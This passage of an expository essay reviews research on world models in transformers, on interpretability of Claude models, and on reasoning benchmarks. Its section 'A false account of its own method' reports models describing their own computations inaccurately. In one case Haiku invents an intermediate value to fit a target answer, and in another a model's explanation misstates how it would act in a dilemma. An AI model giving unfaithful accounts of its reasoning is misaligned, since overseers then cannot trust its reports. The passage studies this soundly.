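2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For example, the answer might be 1 at positions 2 and 5, and 0 elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each task.
4. Give all the copies the same new sequences. If the network generalises by position, two sequences that end at position 2 will get the same answer from any one copy, and sequences that end in different places will often get different answers.

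This gives two scores, one for treating equal states alike and one for telling different states apart. Both are 0 for an uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one. The transformer's top-ranked moves on the line were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each invented task is a simple function of these. Two states can be more or less similar, not just equal or different, so Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an oracle that generalises from the true state. When the oracle gives similar answers for two orbits, the transformer should too, but often it didn't. It also gave similar answers for orbits in very different states. This is stronger evidence than the strange force laws, because it covers many tasks and doesn't depend on a search for formulas.

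The probe's results for Othello are harder to interpret. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 and 0.62, and one with no prior training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues conclude that models trained on Othello don't use the board when they learn new tasks. They found that the models tend to group together different boards that allow the same next moves, which is a natural result of training on next moves.

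But the same paper also reports what happened when both transformers were fine-tuned to say which colour had more discs. The one trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent, so training on moves had taught the network a good deal about the board that it could use for another task. Vafa and colleagues say that models with better probe scores did better on such tasks, but they report the correlation without its sign, and it is negative when calculated from their published scores and accuracies. For Othello, at least, a low probe score doesn't show that a network lacks a usable representation of the board.

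### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit transformer's failure to three missing inductive biases.

One was spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, a transformer treats neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, so it has to learn from the data which are close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained transformer and found that it had only partly learned this. The best linear estimate of a bin's true position from its representation had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without reliable distances, a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

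More data would help, but slowly. In a simplified experiment with waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues measured how the error in this map depends on D, the number of training tokens, and V, the number of bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

If you double the number of bins, you need about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers is easier, because they already contain the information about which points are close.

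Ordinary numbers caused a different problem, instability. When the network predicts a whole orbit, each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up. The simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the version with bins at every dataset size they tried.

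The network could now predict well, but it still hadn't become Newtonian. The remaining bias, temporal locality, concerns how much of the past it can use. In Newton's physics, two recent positions and the force are enough to calculate where a planet goes next. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Without the acceleration, the planet would continue in a straight line. A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

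Liu and colleagues varied the context length, the number of positions the network could use, and then used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse:

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The transformer represented the quantities in Newton's account when its context was short and those in Kepler's when it was long. Its predictions were also more accurate with the long context, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points.

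These numbers need qualifying. Every orbit in the main dataset was around the same sun, so unlike the network trained by Vafa and colleagues, this one never had to infer a mass. Linear probes show that a force can be calculated easily from the activations, but they don't show that the network uses it. And, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, somebody had to know about forces to look for them, and the network never produced an equation.

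### Accuracy and explanation

Chomsky and his co-authors are right that prediction and explanation can come apart. If you had to choose between the two networks by their accuracy, you would pick the one that fits ellipses. But suppose a passing star changes a planet's speed halfway through the recorded positions. The network with the long context would be looking at parts of two different ellipses, neither of which fits all the points. The other would need only two positions after the disturbance. (Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to do better under unfamiliar conditions, but they present this as speculation and didn't test it.)

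The same experiments count against the claim that learning to predict can never lead to more than a description. Both networks were transformers trained only to predict positions, yet one came to represent forces. The theorems about world models don't settle whether a given network will do this, because their premises concern how well an agent copes with changes or with many goals. In these experiments, the outcome depended on design details, including how the network received its coordinates, whether a penalty discouraged memorisation, and how far back its input went.

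This partly supports another of Chomsky's claims, that a learner needs the right constraints to reach an explanation. The useful constraint here was the general assumption that the future depends on the recent past, and a single setting imposed it. But Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know which setting to choose, and choosing the one that best predicted familiar orbits would have been a mistake here.

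### How far the results apply to language models

None of these networks closely resembles a chatbot. Othello has exact rules and 60 possible moves, and a computer can generate as many games as the experimenters want. Text describes a vast range of situations, often incompletely or wrongly, so a network trained on text may have no good model of an economy or a disease, even if one trained on Othello games represents the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* also warns that the Othello network may be much too large for its task, which would let it store many separate rules where a smaller network would need something more general.

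The orbit transformer's failure to find Newton's law is equally weak evidence about language models. Their training data includes the law, along with many derivations and worked examples. The orbit transformer could only output numbers, whereas a reasoning model can write down a formula, check it against the data and try another. The circuits researchers have found inside large language models are more direct evidence of how such models work.

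Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the results were poor, and the formula search didn't recover Newton's law from them. Within one system the masses are fixed, so ten values are enough to notice that the unknown quantity falls with the square of the distance, and a good physicist might well have spotted it. But the models also had to write out all 450 values in a single answer, so they may have failed to find the law or failed to carry out the arithmetic.

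## What has been found inside large language models

You can't tell from a correct answer whether a language model remembered it, used a shortcut or worked it out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, try to tell these apart by examining the model's activations. Unlike with Othello, where they knew every rule they were looking for, they usually have to discover what a large language model's activations represent before they can ask how the model uses them.

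### How researchers trace a computation

Many individual neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond more closely to something a person can name. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. When researchers held this feature at ten times its usual maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

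To follow a whole computation, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work in four steps:

1. Train a second network to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, the largest version had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at any one token.
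2. Run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
3. Delete the features that contributed little, and group those with similar meanings by hand.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or add a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the second network could reach the same answer by a different route.

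These methods capture only part of what a model does. The imitation of Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For a smaller 18-layer model, the imitation and the original ranked the same next token first on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. The graphs also don't explain the model's attention, which moves information from one token to another. When Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to features active at that option but didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

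Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku and got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and they say that even the graphs for these cases capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their results can therefore show that a mechanism exists, but not how often the model uses it.

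### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found both a shortcut and the two-step route, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

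They then tested the route in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. Finally, they took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and put them in place of the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. A memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would not have produced that answer. (The researchers sometimes had to make a stronger change when the substitute wasn't an American state.)

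This is good evidence that Haiku didn't produce the whole answer from its resemblance to earlier sentences. But combining two stored facts isn't an explanation. Nothing in the circuit represents why Austin is the capital, and neither "is in" nor "is the capital of" describes a cause.

Another of their cases comes closer to abduction. They gave Haiku a patient's details and asked for a follow-up question that would help with the diagnosis. They offer the result as a proof of concept that the model can use interpretable internal steps in a medical task. The patient had textbook symptoms that pointed to one clear candidate, so the case doesn't test whether Haiku could think of a diagnosis nobody had written down.

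### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A program that outputs one token at a time could write a rhyming line by improvising until the last word and then looking for a rhyme, or by choosing the rhyme early and writing towards it. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

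Suppressing the "rabbit" features led Haiku to write a different line ending in "habit". The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, where the graph showed the choice being made. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

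When Haiku plans a rhyme, a word it hasn't written yet helps determine the words before it. It can also have two candidate rhymes active at once, as someone comparing hypotheses must. But a rhyme isn't a claim about the world, so choosing one is very different from making a conjecture.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper way to look for intermediate steps. Suppose you change an activation slightly in one of a model's middle layers. The change makes some words more likely and others less likely, both immediately and later in the text. The effect in any one text depends on what that text is about, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers J for each layer. If h is an activation and W is the model's own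 conversion from final activations to scores for tokens, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

scores = W × J × h

The highest-scoring words are those that h, on average, makes the model more likely to produce, even if it never produces them here. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. In its middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for an "ant" component, the answer changed to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The answer changed to match the substitute 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

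Exchanging the middle step took effect at an earlier layer than exchanging the answer did, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it had computed "8". This makes it less likely that the "spider" component already contained a little of "8" and that the exchange changed the answer directly. In a longer example, Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 each reached the top of the lens's list at a later layer than the one before, as the calculation requires.

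Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the same representation to answer different questions. They replaced the representation of France with that of China in prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and each time the model gave the answer for China. Separate memorised associations for each question wouldn't explain why the same swap changed all three answers. But across a wider set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked worst for numbers.

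Some tasks didn't depend on these representations. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

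They next removed the ten strongest such components at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on a multiple-choice exam hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

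The lens has several limits:

- The components it finds account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activations.
- In its basic form it can name only concepts that have a single-token name, and some of its word lists make no sense to the researchers.
- It gives a list of words without the relations between them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear, but the list doesn't record that the spider has the legs.

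The missing relations matter most here, because an explanation consists largely of relations. A list containing "tilt", "sunlight" and "winter" could come from a model of the seasons or from a remembered sentence about them. A better test would change one supposed cause inside the language model and check that its effects change while everything else stays the same. Swapping France for China is a step towards this, although it concerns facts about countries rather than causes.

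Independent evidence is still thin, since Anthropic was studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses the company invited from outside experts. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), is by two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory of consciousness behind the phrase "global workspace". They say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their queries.

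### Addition by parallel paths

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two main paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other processes only the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. People learn a different method at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write 5, carry 1 and then add the tens.

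Interventions mostly confirmed this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the estimate remained intact. Haiku then answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 instead should have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

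The table entry for 6 and 9 is narrow, but Haiku also uses it to add numbers in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers substituted the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

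### The case for many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models do arithmetic with a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule. For example, a neuron might respond whenever one of the numbers falls within a certain range. Together, these rules accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The paper concluded that the models were using a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than a robust general method or memorised answers.

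Ameisen and colleagues strengthened this reading in 2025 with their work on Haiku. They found the same sorts of rules, and almost no features that represented the full answer before the last layers. They prefer to call this a graph of heuristics, because the simple rules feed into more precise ones. Still, if training produced a patchwork even for addition, which has a short, exact method that schoolbooks describe over and over, critics can reasonably expect patchworks in subjects without such a method.

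The removal experiments of 2026 give critics another argument. Removing the representations that two-step reasoning needed left most ordinary text prediction intact, along with the scores on the multiple-choice exam. A model can therefore do well on that kind of exam without much use of its more flexible mechanisms.

However, as with Othello, a network's design can force it to use local rules. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so the feature's totals for each pair of sums add up to the same amount. The feature must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. This means no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step, and the network needs something like table entries as an intermediate step.

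Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent numbers and found evidence of rotations like those in the small network that learned modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two descriptions broadly compatible, and see the features as coarse and fine versions of the same method. So what looks like a patchwork at one level of description may be a fairly regular procedure at another.

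The tools can also make a model look more fragmented than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. When the researchers enlarged the imitating network, the features became narrower, so some of the narrowness must come from the method.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a language model contains mechanisms ranging from memorised fragments to compact general principles, and that we should ask which of them it uses for a given task. Their view fits the evidence better than calling the whole model a pattern-matcher or a reasoner. It also means a model may give a genuine explanation in one subject and rely on shortcuts in another.

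### A false account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel paths as before. They explain the mismatch by proposing that the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, but learned to add through a different process, and that nothing in training forced the two to agree.

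*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same point more generally. A model's explanation of an answer comes from a further computation, which may not use the information that produced the answer. If the explanation omits a cause, the transcript doesn't show whether the second computation didn't use that cause or used it without naming it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further, claiming that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. The lens experiments suggest this is too strong. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept such as "lightning" into a model's activations and asked whether it detected a foreign thought, it named the concept in most trials. Models can apparently report some of the concepts they are using, even if they can't report how they combine them.

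People also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer a plausible cause for their behaviour, much as an observer would. Someone who is wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings may still be able to explain other things, such as why apples fall.

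Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a different failing in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices work. After trying, people lowered their ratings. This study is more relevant to the critics' claim because it concerns explanations of the world rather than of oneself. People also discovered a gap in their understanding by attempting an explanation, which is a modest form of the criticism that Chomsky and his co-authors think machines lack. Haiku's answer about addition gives no sign of a similar check.

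Carrying the 1 does explain why 36 and 59 make 95, so Haiku's answer was wrong only about what had happened inside Haiku. A model's fluent account of a method is therefore poor evidence that the model used it, but the case doesn't show that a model can't explain arithmetic.

Lindsey and colleagues report a more worrying case, in which Haiku had a target answer and worked backwards from it to invent an intermediate value that would lead there. Choosing reasons to suit a conclusion is the opposite of testing a conjecture, and someone reading the written steps could not easily tell that this had happened.

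Models' explanations of their own decisions can still help predict their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict what it will do when the case changes. It reports that explanations from every model tested improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. But one model's explanation of its choice in a dilemma about a car and pedestrians implied that it wouldn't swerve if the pedestrians' genders were swapped, and it did. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) proposes that training might correct such failures, on the hypothesis that a model can learn to use privileged access to its own internals.

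## Written tests of reasoning and explanation

Much of the evidence on how well language models reason comes from written tests, in which the question contains everything the model needs and the model can't collect more information. A model may answer correctly from memory, so researchers often change something that shouldn't affect the reasoning and check whether the score falls. If it does, the model was probably relying on what they changed. Even if the score doesn't fall, the model may be relying on something they didn't change, such as a familiar type of problem.

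### Altered school arithmetic

GSM8K contains more than 8,000 school-level word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It became so popular that some of its test questions may have ended up in training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on them, with eight worked examples before every question.

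Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

The researchers also made the problems longer. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version adds a third rate of 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the answer to $24. The hardest version also takes 25 per cent off any bill over $10, which lowers it to $18. Average accuracy fell with each added clause.

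The largest drops in accuracy came from adding clauses that looked relevant but weren't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185, and so did Meta's Llama 3 8B. One small model's accuracy fell by more than 65 per cent on problems like this. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause mostly didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably match patterns and copy reasoning steps from their training data.

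That diagnosis is convincing for the kiwi problem. In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually has to be subtracted, and the models subtracted it without representing what the sentence meant. But children make the same kind of mistake. Around 1980, French researchers asked primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats. Most pupils combined the numbers and gave an age, because they had learned that every number in a school problem is there for a reason. Their mistake doesn't show that they could never learn to explain anything.

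### How much of the drop was real

Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much scores varied between versions. The best score of Google's Gemma 2 9B was over 12 percentage points above its worst, although every version needed the same reasoning. Chance alone can produce gaps of this size. If a pupil has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right and sits 50 papers of 100 questions, the best result will typically beat the worst by about 18 points. (The gap would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others.)

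*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. The drop from the original problems to the new versions was statistically significant for only eight models, even before any correction for testing 20 at once.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid this. They measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits. The kiwi problem has 44 and 58, so it scores 1.64 + 1.76, or about 3.4. With 440 and 580, it would score about 5.4. After they allowed for number size, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

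The models that got worse seemed to do so for different reasons. Microsoft's phi-2 stopped getting worse when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so it had probably set up the problems correctly and miscalculated. The small Gemma 2B improved when the worked examples listed the known quantities before the solution, which suggests it had been mixing up which number stood for which quantity. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

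This reanalysis weakens the 2024 conclusion but doesn't overturn it. A test built on 100 original problems can easily miss a small drop, so a result that isn't significant doesn't rule one out. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the strongest evidence. On the other hand, the count of 21 models out of 25 is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier, nearly every model would have scored higher on them.

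Neither study shows how models of 2026 would perform. The retest covered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, all from the original list. The example about Oliver's kiwis has been online since October 2024, so it is no better a test of newer models than the one about stubborn John. The templates are more useful, because researchers can fill them with new numbers and write new irrelevant clauses.

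### Collapse on long puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They used four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger without changing the rules. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, both fell to zero accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign that both have the same fundamental limitations.

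One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs, largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

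*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that a complete answer to the largest puzzles would not fit within the models' output limits. At five tokens a move, listing the moves for 15 discs would take more than 160,000 tokens. The reply also points out that the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The test still counted failures on these unsolvable versions against the model.

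Output limits can't fully explain the failures, because the models already made mistakes with ten discs, where the list of moves would have fitted. But accuracy can collapse without any change in how a model reasons. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete seven discs in 88 per cent of attempts, ten discs in 36 per cent and fifteen discs practically never. Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models the algorithm, and it didn't help. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure without a slip, as most people would, but it doesn't show that they had failed to work out the procedure.

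Another result is better evidence that the models rely on familiar material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of the harder river crossings. The reply offers a competing explanation, that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. A simple rule determines every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a river crossing requires trying out possibilities and backing out of dead ends. Testing the models on an unfamiliar puzzle with a simple rule would help to separate the two explanations. Some defenders of the models prefer to ask for a short program that prints the moves. This avoids the problem of length, but the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory.

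### Choosing an explanation and inventing one

Arithmetic and puzzles test whether a model can follow steps to an answer, while tests of abduction require it to explain something. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) surveyed tests of abduction and ran several of them on a range of models, the newest being OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from early 2026. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests.

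| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link two events in a short story (ART) | 87.2 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Identify a likely cause or effect (e-CARE) | 87.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
| Solve a long detective story (True Detective) | 39.7 | 42.9 | 47.0 |
| Name the murderer in a mystery (MuSR) | 68.0 | 60.8 | 92.1 |

The models come close to people on the short items but are far behind on MuSR, where each story has two suspects and a guess is right half the time. The detective stories are hard for both people and models, although the best human solvers get more than 80 per cent. Salimi and colleagues gave all the models the same direct instructions, so these scores may not be the best each could achieve.

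In the test that allows the clearest comparison, which uses medical cases, GPT-5.4 did much better at choosing a diagnosis than at coming up with one. It put the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time when it ranked a list of possibilities, and 63.0 per cent of the time when it had to come up with three itself. Strict marking of disease names may explain some of this gap.

GPT-5.4 sometimes did well when it had to write its own explanations. In a test of explaining how an unlikely outcome might have come about, its answers beat those of paid volunteers in 84 per cent of comparisons. But several of the survey's scores for open-ended answers depended on a language model acting as a judge, and such a judge can give answers higher scores for being fluent.

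Salimi and colleagues also pooled results from three earlier studies and found a median accuracy of 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.50 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. The experiments used different datasets, so the medians partly reflect differences in the tests' difficulty, and Salimi and colleagues advise caution. This weakens the medians' apparent support for the critics' view that a machine can work out what follows from a theory but can't come up with one. "Abduction" also covers tasks too varied for a single average to mean much. In Salimi and colleagues' own experiments, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 per cent on one test of finding a missing premise and 21.5 per cent on another, where several answers may be reasonable but only one is counted as correct.

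They also share Floridi and colleagues' doubt that a correct answer shows real abduction. Inventing a world that the model can't have read about can reduce that doubt.

### Preferring the simpler hypothesis

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, made up such worlds, with nonsense names for kinds of things. The principle in their title says that, other things being equal, a simpler theory is better. One of their puzzles gives these facts:

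- Amy, Pamela, Edward, Debra and Barbara are dalpists.
- All dalpists are liquid, moderate and brown.

It then lists nine observations:

- Jerry is liquid, moderate and brown.
- Barbara, Edward and Debra are rainy.
- Jerry, Pamela and Amy are rompuses.

The task is to write hypotheses that explain all nine. The simplest answer has three. "Jerry is a dalpist" would explain why he has the three properties that every dalpist has. "All dalpists are rainy" would explain why three of the known dalpists are rainy. "All dalpists are rompuses" would explain why Pamela, Amy and Jerry are rompuses, since Pamela and Amy are dalpists and Jerry is one too if the first hypothesis is right.

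Sun and Saparov mark an answer in three ways. It is valid if it explains every observation, and it gets full credit under the strict measure only if it matches the simplest answer. They also give it a quality score, which is zero for an answer that leaves something unexplained and otherwise

quality = average uses per proposed hypothesis / average uses per hypothesis in the simplest answer

A hypothesis is "used" each time it appears in the explanation of an observation. In the simplest answer, "Jerry is a dalpist" is used four times, because it explains his three properties and helps to explain why he is a rompus. The other two hypotheses are used three times each, so the average is 10/3, or about 3.33.

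Suppose a model keeps the first two hypotheses but replaces the third with "Jerry is a rompus", "Pamela is a rompus" and "Amy is a rompus". This answer is still valid, but three of its five hypotheses only repeat facts given in the puzzle. If each of these three counts as one use, the five hypotheses have 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1 uses, an average of 1.8. The quality is 1.8 / 3.33, or 0.54.

The simplest answer is more likely to be wrong than a repeated observation, because it implies that Amy and Pamela are rainy and that Barbara, Edward and Debra are rompuses, which nobody has observed. If models produced only the most probable statements, as Chomsky and his co-authors suppose, they should repeat the observations. Sun and Saparov did find models doing this, but on puzzles as small as this one the models' accuracy was mostly above 80 per cent. So at least in easy cases, models can propose general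 rules that go beyond the evidence.

Their performance fell quickly as the worlds grew more complicated. The larger worlds have kinds within kinds, in the way that ragdolls are cats and cats are mammals. Most models fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 when one more level was added, although the average number of hypotheses they had to find rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3, both reasoning models, did better than Llama 3 70B. In the smaller worlds, their answers were nearly always valid but were noticeably less often the simplest, and this gap persisted in larger worlds.

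Other common mistakes included reversing a rule (turning "all cats are mammals" into "all mammals are cats") and adding hypotheses that explained nothing new. Reversing a rule is plainly an error of reasoning, but an answer with too many hypotheses is harder to judge, because the sample prompts require hypotheses that explain all the observations but don't require as few as possible. Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human-level parsimony, but the people in their study only chose between three candidate answers and didn't have to write their own.

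### Syllogisms in reverse

In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) built tests of abduction from one of Peirce's examples. A syllogism applies a rule to a particular case. If everything in the bag was white and these balls were in the bag, then these balls are white. In abduction, we start with the rule and the white balls, and infer that the balls may have come from the bag.

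Each of the 216 problems offered a hypothesis, its opposite and "neither", and "neither" was correct in half of them. Suppose everything white was in the bag, and these balls are white. It follows that the balls were in the bag, but that doesn't explain why they are white, so the right answer is "neither". Such problems test whether a model can tell an explanation from a consequence. GPT-4 never chose "neither" in the 108 problems where it was correct. It scored 42 per cent overall, less than the 50 per cent it would have got by always answering "neither", and 72 per cent on matching problems in deduction.

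Worked examples lowered GPT-4's score on abduction to 29 per cent but raised Llama 3 70B's from 37 to 75, so not all language models fail in this way. Like people, the models also showed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. GPT-4 was right 47 per cent of the time when the rule agreed with common sense and 35 per cent when the rule contradicted it, as "All things that are made in the sweet restaurant are spicy" does.

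Abe and colleagues tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all of which are now old. They also limited each response to ten tokens, so no model could write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. A reasoning model allowed to do so might do much better.

### Explanations that draw on training

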